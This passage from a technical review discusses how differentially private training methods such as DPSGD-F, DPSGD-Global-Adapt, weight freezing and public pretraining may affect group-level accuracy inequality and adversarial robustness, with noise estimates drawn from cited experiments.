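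The paper does not report accuracy by digit, so the method's effect on inequality is unknown. It could make the inequality worse, because private networks often learn common examples first, and weights that will later be important for a rare group may still be small when the method selects which weights to freeze.

### Would these models also resist attacks better?

None of these experiments tested the resulting models under attack, so any link between reducing inequality and improving robustness is theoretical. In Xu and Chen's bound, an attack adds the same amount to every group's loss. A method that lowers a rare group's clean loss therefore also lowers the bound on its loss under attack, as long as the amount the attack adds does not grow.

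DPSGD-F could increase that term. The noise is proportional to the largest clipping norm, so if one group's norm is 3 and the learning rate stays the same, each update has three times as much noise as with C = 1. In Boenisch and colleagues' experiments, a higher C made networks more fragile. The risk was probably small in Xu and colleagues' MNIST runs because their learning rate was only 0.01. By the earlier formula, even a norm of 3 would add up to only about 0.01 of noise in each weight, well below the levels at which those networks clearly became fragile.

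DPSGD-Global-Adapt avoids this increase. For a given learning rate and C₀, the noise in each update does not depend on Z. But the useful part of the update shrinks as Z grows, so a network could end up with weaker features and just as much noise in its weights.

Freezing weights has the clearest theoretical case. In the earlier linear example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in 783 useless weights cut the l2 distance to the boundary from 1 to 0.34. Keeping 77% of those weights frozen at zero would raise the l2 distance to about 0.60 and the l∞ distance from 0.016 to 0.065. In practice, the benefit would be smaller because frozen weights keep their random starting values and any noise from the first rounds.

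Public pretraining gives no such assurance, and the pretrained private models that Bu and Zhang attacked ranged from fairly robust to almost defenceless. Pretraining can shorten training, but the total noise is not always small. For Berrada and colleagues' CheXpert model at ε = 8, the same formula gives a total of about 0.024 per weight after 3,000 steps, close to the 0.027 for the LeNet of Tursynbek and colleagues. At ε = 1, each step added more noise, but there were only 375 steps, so the total is about 0.016.
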